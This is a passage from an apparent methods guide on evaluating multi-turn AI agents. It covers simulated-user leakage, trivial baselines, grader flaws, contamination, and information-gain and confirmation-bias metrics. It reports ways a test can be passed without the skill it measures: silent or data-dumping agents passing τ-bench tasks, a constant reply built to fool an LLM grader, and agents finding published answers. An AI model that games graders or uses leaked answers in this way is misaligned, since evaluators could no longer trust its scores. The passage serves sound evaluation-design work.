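Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) also audited their simulated users in *τ-Knowledge*, and their result looks far better. Two annotators labelled every user message in 194 transcripts, two from each of the test's 97 banking tasks. Only 4 transcripts (2.1%) contained what they call a task-critical error. Yet when Jain and Sandhu ran 97 tasks from the same banking domain, their simulated users broke a rule in 12% to 25% of episodes, depending on the user model. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because a true rate much above 5% would be unlikely to produce only 4 errors in 194 transcripts.

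The main reason is that the audits count different things. A task-critical error is one that could stop even a correct agent from succeeding, such as a made-up answer to a security question. John Smith's opening could not do that, so it would be a benign error at most in this audit, and Shi and colleagues give no count of those. They say they wanted to rule out simulated users that unfairly penalise or reward agents, but they report a number only for the penalties.

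In an earlier audit, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, reported both how many conversations contained any user error and how many contained a critical one. The user made some error in 47 of 100 airline conversations, 20 of 50 retail conversations and 8 of 50 phone support conversations. The errors were critical in 13, 6 and 3 of these, respectively. Counting only critical errors therefore reduces the number of faulty conversations in the same transcripts by between 60% and 75%.

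Barres and colleagues found that simulated users had the lowest error rate in phone support, while Jain and Sandhu found phone support to be by far the worst domain. The two studies used different user models and graders, but their design may also explain the difference. Barres and colleagues credit the low error rate to the simulated user's tools, which tie its statements to the actual state of the phone. Such tools can keep the user from inventing a signal reading, but they don't prevent it from giving its name before anyone asks.

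So a low error rate for the simulated user is reassuring only if the definition of an error includes unwanted help.

### Comparison with human users

These audits all check whether the simulated user followed its instructions, but a simulated user could follow them perfectly and still behave unlike a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the tested model. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users.

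GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, and lower with the four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions.

The simulated users put more information into each message than people did. A typical person might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulator often gives the full name, email address, order number and date. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns and 1% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as an "easy mode" for the tested model.

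That description fits the success rates, but the study doesn't show that early disclosure caused them. The simulators were also more polite and less likely to accuse the agent of a mistake. If early disclosure has as little effect on the pass rate as Jain and Sandhu found, these differences may account for much of the gap. People may also have misread their instructions, which would lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to the tested model. The 77.8% is the best result among 31 simulators, so luck probably contributed to it.

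Prompting a model to act more like a person does not reliably fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall score for human resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Writing rules for the answerer

Before running a test, its designers should write down every fact the answerer holds and what the tested model must do to get it. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, build this list into the tasks. They start with a complete request, such as one to summarise an article in five bullet points with a focus on the economic implications, and cut it down to "Help me work on this article". The details they removed (the kind of task, the format and the focus) become the hidden items. Their simulated user reveals an item only if a question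 matches it, and otherwise gives a reply that contains no information.

An answerer can also give information away by correcting wrong guesses. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test in which agents handle everyday tasks, the simulated user may correct a wrong value that the agent states, as long as the action can still be changed. This is sensible for a customer, but it lets an agent learn the time of a dinner by guessing and waiting for the correction. A test that measures questioning needs a rule on whether such a guess counts as asking.

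Some designs make leaks easier to find afterwards. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the hidden information into levels, from hints up to the reference answer. The simulated user must mark each reply with the highest level it has disclosed. A reader can then search the transcripts for high levels instead of reading them in full. Since the simulated user marks its own replies, someone still needs to check a sample of those marked as harmless.

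### Scoring the answerer separately

The answerer should have its own score, covering both successes and failures, that counts errors that help the tested model separately from errors that hurt it. A short program can do much of this. For example, if the hidden facts include a phone number, the program can find the first message that contains it and show the tested model's previous message, which should have asked for it. A judge model or a person needs to check facts that can be phrased in many ways.

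The checker needs testing too, and planting faults is a good way to do it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed real work sessions with normal simulated users and with deliberately faulty ones. They planted ten kinds of fault, including telling users to approve broken work, making them stop early, and having them put all their requirements into the opening messages. They then ran four existing sets of metrics, none of which detected more than six kinds of fault. The best metric in one set almost always scored groups of users told to approve broken work higher than groups of normal users.

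Their own metrics detected all ten, but one measure of realism was misleading. It compared whole groups of simulated users with real users and missed the early stops, which only a check of individual conversations caught. The normal simulated users had talked for longer than real people do, so cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic.

A smaller version of this test takes an afternoon. One can instruct the answerer to give away one hidden fact in its first reply, run 20 episodes and check whether the fidelity score drops. If it doesn't, a high score in the real runs is little evidence that the answerer didn't leak information.

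### Swapping the answerer

Another check is to run the same tested model with two or three different answerers, as Jain and Sandhu did, preferably several times per task. Changing the answerer affects scores more in some tests than in others. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where agents operate apps and can consult a user, changing the user model gave standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on two measures of GPT-5.5's success, compared with about 5 points across the seven mean rewards in UserProxyBench.

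A small spread means that the choice of user model hardly matters, but the users may still all leak the same facts. Changing the disclosure rule instead of the model tests for this more directly. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) does so for companion chatbots. Its simulated user opens up depending on how the chatbot behaves, and the researchers can remove the information about this rule while leaving everything else the same. A customer-service test could run each task with a user that waits for questions and again with one that states everything at the start. If a model scores the same with both, its pass rate is not evidence that it can gather information.

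### What a closed set of replies costs

The strongest safeguard, where a task allows it, is the filter suggested earlier for situation puzzles, which lets through only a few fixed replies. A simulated customer needs a wider range of replies, but a designer can still restrict it to a list of facts and a stock refusal. In *MultiVerse*, the simulated user can only answer requests for clarification, using a short list of hidden items. Human reviewers found no broken guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations. A language model is still used to match questions to items, so errors can occur, but the restriction makes them rarer and easier to spot.

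Restricting the answerer to a script can make it less realistic. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, with a new agent and a simulated programmer. When the simulated programmer had a list of goals, in 77.5% of replays it asked for something earlier than the real programmer had. A scripted programmer, limited to the messages in the recording, did so in only 12.9%. But in 96.1% of its replays, the scripted programmer gave at least one passive reply, accepting whatever the agent had done or telling it to carry on, because the new agent had taken a different path and nothing in the script fitted.

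As a compromise, their own simulator records what the programmer wanted and the conditions under which each request came up, then writes new messages when those conditions are met. It sent messages too early in 33.1% of replays and was passive in 5.6%.

A closed set of replies can also penalise good questions. If the designer didn't think of a fact, or the tested model asks for it in unexpected words, the answerer gives the stock refusal and the model loses a turn. These replies also contain no half-remembered dates, misunderstandings or impatience, so the test can't show how a model copes with them.

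This drawback is usually acceptable for a puzzle or a test of questioning skill, because the results aren't meant to describe customers. A company choosing a support agent, however, needs results that apply to its customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people take the user's role in a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Evaluators should report whether the agents ranked the same in both.

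## Running baselines that do no reasoning

A baseline is a simple player that evaluators run for comparison. In a multi-turn test, the most useful baselines are players that can't be reasoning over several turns, because they ask nothing, do nothing, or send the same message whatever comes back. Their score is the floor, which a model can reach without the ability under test. These runs take little compute, and some don't even need a language model. Yet *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used tests of AI agents and found that only one included results for any trivial player.

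### Answering without asking

*MediQ* (2024) turns medical exam questions into consultations. The tested model is given a patient's age, gender and main complaint, and can question a simulated patient about the rest of the record before it picks an answer. In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, little appetite and no energy, and the model must choose between diazepam, paroxetine, zolpidem and trazodone. The hidden part of the record mentions hopelessness and weight loss, but the symptoms given at the start already hint at depression, and two of the four drugs are antidepressants. If she does have depression, a model that picks one of those two at random has a 50% chance of being correct without asking any questions.

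*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tested how often this works by giving the MediQ cases to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without letting it ask questions.

| Cases | Correct from the opening alone | Correct from the full record |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD (dermatology) | 69% | 91% |
| MedQA, development set | 60% | 88% |
| MedQA, test set | 58% | 86% |

A model that answers from the opening information in a case, without asking any questions, is right roughly 60% to 70% of the time. This baseline exposes premature termination by showing how little a model loses when it answers at once. *MediQ* also includes a stricter version, in which the model sees only the question and the answer options, with no patient information. Comparing the two shows how much of the model's accuracy comes from the opening information and how much from the options.

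A model can also score below this floor. When the models in *MediQ* were free to ask questions, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they had to answer from the opening. An experiment with GPT-3.5 suggests that its questions brought in useful information, but that it failed to use this information in the form of a dialogue. Deleting the repeated questions from its conversations and rewriting the rest as an ordinary paragraph raised its accuracy by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above the floor.

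The models also asked no questions in most cases, so part of the drop may come from the different instructions. A no-question run should use the same prompt as the real test, except that it doesn't allow the model to ask questions.

### Reading a score above its floor

Suppose a model gets 70% on a test like this and its no-question floor is 60%. Questioning then added at most 10 points. With score $s$, floor $f$ and ceiling $c$, the share of the available room that the model used is

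$$g = \frac{s - f}{c - f}$$

With a ceiling of 100%, the share is 10/40, or 25%. A fairer ceiling is the model's own accuracy with the full record, since asking questions can't make up for medical knowledge the model lacks. With a ceiling of 88%, the share is 10/28, or 36%. The best system in *MediQ*, which rated its own confidence before deciding whether to ask or answer, closed 51.2% of the gap between accuracy with only the opening and accuracy with the full record.

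The 10 points are an upper limit because they include the effect of anything else that differs between the two runs, such as a leak from the answerer or extra time to think. They are also a net figure, so out of 100 cases, the model might get 18 right only when it can ask and 8 right only when it can't. The standard error of the 10-point gain would then be 5 points, so 100 cases are barely enough to show that asking helped. Running both versions on the same cases shows which cases fall into each group, and the eight losses are worth reading.

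Each tested model needs its own floor, because a model that knows more medicine guesses better. If one model scores 75% with a floor of 68% and another scores 70% with a floor of 50%, the first diagnoses more accurately, but the second gained far more from its questions (20 points compared with 7).

### Doing nothing

In τ-bench, the customer service test described earlier, an agent can pass some tasks without reading the customer's message. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returns an empty reply, and it succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

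The passes come from requests that the agent is supposed to refuse. A customer might ask to cancel a non-refundable ticket for a refund. A competent agent looks up the booking, sees that the policy forbids the refund, and declines. The database stays unchanged, and the task requires no particular information in the agent's messages, so the program passes the agent. It would also pass an agent that never looked up the booking, so this baseline reveals when a grader rewards giving up.

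The empty agent also scores misleadingly well on reliability. Because it behaves identically in every run, its pass^k (the chance that all *k* runs succeed) stays at 38% as *k* grows, while a real agent's falls.

It is better to report an agent's success on the 19 airline tasks that an empty reply passes separately from its success on the other 31, because a high score on the 19 alone is weak evidence that the agent understood the policy. Subtracting the empty agent's score from a real agent's would be a mistake. MediQ tests the same model with and without questions, but here the empty agent and GPT-4o may pass quite different tasks. GPT-4o can fail a task that the empty agent passes, for example by granting the forbidden refund.

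Four of the 13 agents in *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard from Princeton University, have an accuracy below the 38% that an agent would get by never responding.

The test's successor, τ²-bench, still has this problem. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) checked 146 of its airline and banking tasks by running agents whose correct result they knew in advance. An agent that did nothing earned full marks on 23 of the 50 airline tasks.

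They also tested near-misses, which are correct solutions with one step removed or one value slightly changed. On another 33 tasks, the grader rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it rejected only 53% of the near-misses. Only 89 of the 146 tasks passed every check. A test can therefore give an empty run a score of zero and still pass agents that skip a required step. Near-misses take more work to create than an empty reply, but a program can generate them from the reference solution.

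### Faulty tasks that lower the score

Tasks that a correct agent cannot pass can distort results as much as tasks that an agent can pass without reasoning. The Princeton leaderboard lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers the other 26, some answer keys contain wrong passenger details, and others require actions that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that the customer has no right to cancel. Some tasks are ambiguous, and some are impossible because they refer to dates that have already passed.

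The 13 agents average 44% on all 50 tasks and 62% on the 26 clean ones. If both lists contain the same agents, they average only about 25% on the faulty tasks. These faults mostly lower agents' scores, while tasks that can be passed by doing nothing raise them, so the overall airline score has errors in both directions. The clean subset also needs its own do-nothing run, because Princeton's listed reasons for removing tasks don't include being passable by doing nothing.

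How evaluators look for faults affects which ones they find. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 read the transcripts of failed τ-bench runs, together with the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the task was to blame. This is a sensible way to find unfair failures, but it can't find undeserved passes because it doesn't include successful runs.

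Later versions repaired many tasks. *SABER* (2025) used a corrected set called τ-Bench Verified, and the maintainers released their own revision, τ³-bench, in March 2026. According to Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked banking tasks from the same release, so they probably tested the revised airline tasks too. If so, some tasks could still be passed without reasoning after the repairs.

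Cao complains that the maintainers changed the customers' instructions and the answer keys but left unclear policies alone. For instance, the airline's policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but allows any customer to upgrade to a better cabin. The policy text the agent reads still doesn't cover a customer who upgrades first and then asks for the change, and τ³-bench accepts this workaround in one task but rejects it in another.

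Such gaps don't affect all models equally. Cao found seven airline tasks in τ²-bench where the policy supports more than one answer. Leaving them out raised GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5%, but raised Kimi-K2-Thinking's and Mistral-Large-3's by less than one point each. Cao reads this as a sign that the score depends on whether a model shares the task writer's interpretation. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only seven tasks, each run four times per model. But all three models failed the same task in all four runs, which is reason enough to check its answer key.

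### Sending the same reply every time

A player that always sends the same text can't be responding to what it reads, so if it scores well, the grader is rewarding something other than the answer. In 2024, for example, Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that one constant response scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations graded by a language model. They had designed the response to fool the grader, so an ordinary stock phrase might not have scored as well.

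Many graders now compare a reply with a list of required facts instead of giving it a general mark for quality. Zhu and colleagues' 2025 checklist includes resistance to manipulation as a separate item for any test that uses a model as a grader. WebArena, a popular test of web browsing, failed that item.

Grading against a list of facts makes a constant reply much less likely to pass, because one text can't contain the right facts for hundreds of different tasks, but the grader can still be unreliable. MCP-Atlas, a set of 500 tasks, uses a model to check each answer against a list of claims. Zhang and colleagues found that this model changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given the same input twice, even with its randomness setting at zero. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. They didn't test a constant reply, so it is unknown whether one could fool this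 grader.

Graders that are ordinary programs have a similar weakness. On a few τ-bench tasks, the program checks the agent's messages for text as short as "4". Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a second trivial agent that prints everything in the database, whatever the customer wants. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than the silent agent on both. The extra passes come from tasks where the printed data included the required text. Limiting message length would prevent most of these passes, as would checking that the agent stated the fact in answer to the question.

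In a multi-turn test, a baseline that always sends the same message can test the answerer as well as the grader. In a situation puzzle, the player can ask for the solution in every round, then submit the last reply as its guess. If it ever wins, the answerer has leaked the solution. In a customer service test, the agent can write only "Please tell me more". The number of hidden facts it collects shows how much the simulated customer volunteers, and a model shouldn't get credit for obtaining those facts.

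### Replaying old puzzles

A model that has seen a puzzle in training may know the solution before it asks anything. Dong and colleagues suspected this of DeepSeek because it guessed several key elements of a solution within very few rounds, without asking about the core of the story. They couldn't confirm it because they had no access to the training data, and even with access, finding a particular puzzle in it would have been difficult. The model could also have guessed correctly without having seen the puzzle.

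They recommend testing models on new puzzles or on heavily altered old ones, but report no such comparison. Running the models without letting them ask questions would have been an easy first step. The solutions in their collection contain details that nobody could work out from the story, such as which colour of apple poisoned which group of people. A model that supplies those details at once has almost certainly seen the puzzle. A model that fails to supply them may still have seen it, since it may remember the solution only partly and recall the rest after a few helpful replies.

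The comparison with new puzzles needs a control, because the new puzzles may simply be harder. If every model scores 8 points lower on them, difficulty is the likely reason, but if one model drops by 25 points and the others by 8, memorization of the old puzzles is a good explanation for the difference. Human players who know neither set can also serve as a control. The sets also need to be fairly large. With 176 puzzles in each, a drop of less than 10 points could easily be due to chance.

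Altered puzzles can give more direct evidence of memorization. In "Sweet Dreams", the father can read during the blackout because he is blind and uses Braille. A tester could keep the story but change the explanation to a tablet with a lit screen. A model that reasons from the replies should find this easily, perhaps more easily than the original, but one that remembers the puzzle may keep asking about blindness after the replies have ruled it out, or submit the old solution. Those errors can be traced to the original puzzle, whereas a lower success rate doesn't reveal why the model failed.

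Test answers can reach a model in other ways too. The logs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) show web-browsing agents that came across the test's published answers while working on a task, though some did not use them. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed all of one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. New tasks guard against both problems if they stay unpublished until the runs are over.

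### Task families with the same opening

A designer can fix the no-question floor in advance instead of measuring it afterwards. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* does this with task families, groups of tasks that share an opening and differ only in the hidden answer. None of the seven earlier tests in its comparison controls for guessing in this way.

In its example, the model has to identify an animal and knows only that it can swim. The possible answers are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle, and the model plays all four games. If it answers without asking, it has no way to tell the games apart. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that it gives the answer $y$. This is the same in every game, so over a family of $m$ tasks its expected accuracy is

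$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} q(y) \le \frac{1}{m}$$

For the four animals, that is at most 25%, regardless of what the model knows about zoology or which animal it prefers. Memorising the answer to one of the four tasks doesn't help either, because the opening fits the other three equally well. By contrast, the floor of 60% to 70% on MediQ came from knowledge that made some answers more likely than others.

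Guessing still scores well when families are small. If the hidden answer is just true or false, a guesser gets half of the tasks right. One remedy is to count a family as solved only if the model gets every member right. A model that always guesses the same animal then scores zero, and one that picks at random solves all four games in only one of 256 families on average. But a model that reasons well also fails the whole family if it makes a single mistake, so it makes sense to report both this score and the share of individual tasks solved.

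Tasks in the same family can differ a lot in difficulty. Asking about gills identifies a shark in one reply, but identifying a turtle takes three: no gills, lays eggs, no feathers. A model that asks about gills first will look efficient on one task and slow on the other, although it followed the same plan. Evaluations should therefore average turn counts over whole families.

Families are easy to build when a program generates the tasks, but much harder when people write them. A good situation puzzle has one surprising explanation, and few stories have four that are equally satisfying. In medicine, giving a common illness and a rare one equal weight removes the advantage of guessing, but a good doctor is supposed to know which is more likely. Such a family measures how well a model asks questions. To predict how often the model would be right about real patients, a test needs to include the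 illnesses in their usual proportions. It also needs a run in which the model asks no questions, to show how much of the score comes from knowing those proportions.

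## Measuring repetitive and one-track questioning

A model can beat every baseline above and still question badly. For example, the player that Dong and colleagues observed asked 14 questions in a row about who had taken a daughter away. It asked whether her father had taken her, then her mother, then her sister, and the answer was no each time. Dong and colleagues don't say whether the player won, but with 50 rounds per puzzle, it had time to work through every relative, change the subject and still explain the story. If it did, the success rate would have counted the game as an ordinary win.

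Dong and colleagues compare this habit to brute force. Chen and colleagues argue that situation puzzles are hard to brute-force because the scenarios are varied. That is probably true of guessing the whole explanation, but a model that keeps asking about one part of the story can still run through the likely answers to that part.

### What a question is worth

A good question is one whose reply should rule out a lot. *Expected information gain* measures this as the average amount of uncertainty that the reply will remove. If each candidate answer $c$ has probability $p(c)$, the uncertainty before the question is the entropy

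$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

measured in bits. The expected gain from question $q$ is

$$EIG(q) = H - \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,H_a$$

where $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability of reply $a$, and $H_a$ is the entropy that remains after it.

Suppose eight people are equally likely to have taken the daughter, which makes the entropy 3 bits. If the player asks whether one particular person did it, there is a 1/8 chance of a yes, which leaves no uncertainty, and a 7/8 chance of a no, which leaves seven suspects and 2.81 bits. The expected gain is 3 − 7/8 × 2.81, or 0.54 bits. If four of the suspects are men and the player instead asks whether the culprit is a man, either reply leaves four suspects and 2 bits. The gain is 1 bit, the most that a yes/no question can give.

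With eight suspects, a player that names them one at a time needs 4.4 questions on average and seven at worst, while a player that halves the list each time always needs three. With 32 suspects, the first player needs 16.5 questions on average and the second needs five. Under a 50-round cap, both players win every game, so they get the same score. Under a 15-round cap like SPLAT's, the first player would lose more than half of its games with 32 suspects. A generous limit therefore makes one-at-a-time questioning harder to see in the score.

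One-track questioning is more wasteful if the list of suspects may itself be wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody took the daughter and she left on her own, with the other half of the probability split equally among the eight suspects. Asking whether her father took her then gains 0.34 bits, while asking whether anyone took her gains 1 bit. A player that never asks whether anyone took her may spend 14 rounds on a premise that one reply could have ruled out.

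### Measuring the gain in a real game

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* calculates the probability of each candidate answer in 20 Questions after the game has ended, because a real game doesn't supply these probabilities. The main set has 405 candidate animals, places, foods and objects. A language model judges whether the answer to each question would be yes or no for each candidate, or "pass" if neither fits, which takes up to 8,100 judgments for a full game. A program starts with equal probabilities and updates them after every turn. It multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.98 if the candidate fits the reply the player received, by 0.02 if it contradicts that reply, and by 0.5 if the judgment was "pass", then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. No candidate's probability drops to zero, so one mistaken reply can't permanently eliminate the right answer.

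Later questions have less uncertainty left to remove, so the researchers divide each question's information gain by the entropy before it was asked. Naming one of eight suspects removes 18% of the uncertainty on average, and halving the list removes 33%. When two suspects remain, naming one removes all of it.

To check the measure, they showed one annotator 200 pairs of questions, each pair written for the same point in a game. The annotator chose the question that would better narrow down the possibilities, without seeing the scores or the hidden answer. The choice matched the higher-scoring question in 153 pairs (76.5%), compared with 50% by chance. When the annotator was most confident, the match was 86.5%. This is decent support for a narrow claim, since the annotator judged the same property that the formula computes. The pairs also came from turns 2 to 8, before a long fixation would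 have run its course. (A second set, of general objects, has 200 hidden answers but only 188 candidates. Unless some answers repeat, at least 12 of them were missing from the list.)

Models whose questions had similar average gains differed substantially in how often they named the target. When different models were given the same finished dialogue and asked for the answer, stronger models identified the target more often, so some of the failures came from poor use of the replies. Answerer errors explain few of the failures, since an audit found no such error in 110 of 111 games, while the player failed in 72%.

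This swap needs no new games and helps diagnose a low score. If a stronger model can name the answer from a weak model's transcript, the weak model's questions were good enough.

Evaluators can also plot the remaining entropy turn by turn. For most models it fell quickly at first and then levelled off, because their later questions failed to separate the last few similar candidates. One-track questioning would also flatten the curve, so a reader has to check the transcript at the flat stretch to find the cause.

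### Testing a guess by trying to break it

Another form of one-track questioning is to keep looking for support for a favourite guess, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In a classic 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to work it out. Someone who suspects "each number goes up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, get a yes, and become more confident. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, so every test of this sort gets a yes and can't show that the guess is wrong.

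*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test for language models. The model starts with a triple that fits a hidden rule. In each of 45 turns, it states its current guess at the rule, proposes a new triple and is told whether that triple fits. It gets no feedback on its guesses. The 80 test episodes pair each of 20 starting triples with four rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime", and the model gets it once with each rule. These are task families like the ones in the previous section.

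The researchers measure the habit by dividing the number of tests that contradict the model's current guess by the number that fit it. The count stops at the first correct guess, if there is one. A second language model translates each guess into a short program that checks whether the triple fits the guess. One of the researchers reviewed 200 of these checks by hand and agreed with 197.

The study's eleven models include three Qwen3 models counted twice, once with "thinking" (written reasoning before each reply) on and once with it off. The table shows the results with the ordinary prompt.

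| Model | Thinking | Solved | Solved on the first guess | Mean turns to success | Contradicting ÷ fitting tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 6% | 1% | 5.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 23% | 18% | 3.00 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 33% | 23% | 4.93 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | off | 21% | 5% | 9.37 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | off | 11% | 11% | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 21% | 9% | 10.88 | 0.15 |
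| Qwen3-14B | on | 34% | 13% | 7.39 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 41% | 15% | 10.83 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | on | 35% | 8% | 8.10 | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 50% | 11% | 11.75 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | on | 73% | 9% | 11.14 | 0.66 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current models. Every ratio is below 1, so every model chose tests that fitted its guess more often than tests that didn't. Across models and prompts, higher ratios were associated with higher success, with and without thinking.

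But success and questioning habits can also move in opposite directions. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14 as contradicting tests dropped from a third of all tests to an eighth. Seven extra solved episodes out of 80 could be luck, but the two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way, and the three models' combined total rose from 49 solved episodes to 77 out of 240.

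The success rate understates Qwen3-32B's improvement, because thinking also reduced its wins on the first guess from 18 to 12. In the episodes where it had to test something, it solved 8 of 62 without thinking and 21 of 68 with it. Thinking made the model look like a slightly better investigator by success rate alone and a much worse one by the ratios alone. Perhaps it learned more from each reply, as the stronger models did with the finished 20 Questions dialogues, but the study doesn't test this.

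People fall into the same habit. Dong and colleagues say that humans usually change focus after a few attempts, but they report no human games. In Wason's experiment, only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. Before that announcement, their ratio was 1.79, while the others' was 0.24. Wason's participants could announce a rule whenever they liked, but the models had to guess every turn, so the ratios aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that a human baseline should come from recorded games rather than an impression of how people play.

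### Fast wins from a model that rarely wins

GPT-4o found the rule in nine of 80 episodes, each time on its first guess and without running a test. Its mean turns to success is therefore 0.00, which makes it look like the best model in the table. The metric leaves out the other 71 episodes, in which it never found the rule.

As with Yue and colleagues' turn counts, the average covers only solved episodes. If each failure counts as 45 turns, GPT-4o averages about 40 and Gemini-2.5-Pro about 20. Reporting first-guess wins separately also shows how much of the success rate required no investigation, which for GPT-4o was all of it.

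### Prompts that counter the habit

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts based on methods psychologists developed for people. With "Think-in-Opposites", the model must pick a feature of the previous example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. With "Dual-Goal", it must find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. The two groups have neutral names so that a "no" doesn't look like a failure.

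They report that the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the average for only the six rows with thinking on. In the five rows with thinking off, the average was 19% with the ordinary prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. Across all eleven rows and both prompts, success rose from 32% to 39%.

Trying harder to disprove their guesses may not be why models succeeded more. Success and the ratio both rose on average for the models with thinking on, but Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success from 50% to 59% and left its ratio almost unchanged, at 0.37. GPT-4o's success rose from 11% to 16% while its ratio fell. The prompt also includes advice that a feature is probably irrelevant if it can be reversed without breaking the rule, which could help a model interpret replies whatever it chooses to test.

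In a second task, the "Blicket" game, the model has to work out which objects switch on a machine. Think-in-Opposites raised the ratio from 1.00 to 1.33 for Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off, but the model's success rate fell from 64% to 56%. So a higher ratio is not in itself an improvement.

### Tests that fit a guess can be rational

In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that a test which fits one's guess is not necessarily biased, because it can disprove the guess if the true rule is narrower. Suppose the guess is "all odd" and the rule is "all end with 1". The triple 3, 5, 7 fits the guess but gets a no, which disproves the guess. The triple 2, 4, 6 does not fit the guess, so the no it gets is consistent with the guess and cannot disprove it.

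Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are narrow, such as "all prime numbers" and "all cube numbers", and the results by type of rule largely support the objection. For rules about sign, such as "all positive", the six models with thinking on solved 13 of 90 episodes with the ordinary prompt and 65 of 90 with Dual-Goal. For rules about number properties, three of which are narrow and two broad, they solved 97 of 150 with the ordinary prompt and 86 of 150 with Dual-Goal. Looking for counterexamples helped a lot where the models had guessed something too specific, but made no difference or did slight harm elsewhere. The types of rule also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

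Expected information gain handles both cases. In this example, the starting triple is 97, 67, 37, its four possible rules are equally likely, and the model guesses "all prime".

| Test | Fits the guess? | Rules that would give a yes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89, 67, 13 | yes | all four | 0 bits |
| 13, 67, 89 | yes | all except "non-increasing" | 0.81 bits |
| 9, 8, 6 | no | "non-increasing" and "all positive" | 1 bit |
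| −4, 6, 8 | no | none | 0 bits |

The ratio gives the same credit to the best test here (9, 8, 6) and a worthless one (−4, 6, 8). It also counts 13, 67, 89 as a sign of bias, although this test is nearly as good as the best one.

Unlike the gain, the ratio doesn't require a list of possible rules. It only requires the model to state a guess before each test, though that guess is imperfect evidence of what the model would settle on. When the researchers had Qwen3-8B answer again from the same point in the conversation, it gave the same guess 82% of the time on average. The gain is the better measure when a designer has a list, as with generated tasks, but when there isn't one, a low ratio is a reason to read some transcripts.

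### Credit for any correct guess

The success rates above measure any-turn success, which counts a correct guess even if the model abandons it in the next turn. They can therefore overstate how often models discover the rule, since a model may name the right rule in turn 10 and end the game with a different one.

This rule also weakens the protection that task families give. When four episodes share the same opening, a model that ignores the replies can get at most 25% of its first guesses right, and no model in the table exceeds 23%. But if every guess counts, a model could solve all four episodes without reading any replies by guessing "all prime", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime" in turn.

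A smaller experiment in the same study shows how high this floor can be. To rule out the effect of a model's preferences among rules, Jhaveri and colleagues listed 12 equally likely rules in the prompt and allowed four tests and five guesses. The three Qwen3 models solved between 69% and 79% of the episodes. A player that guessed five different rules from the list without using the tests would solve 5/12, or 42%. A score of 79% is still good, but less impressive when compared with 42% instead of zero.

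Counting every guess also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect guesses, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes an episode in which all 45 guesses are wrong is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{45} \approx 0.36$$

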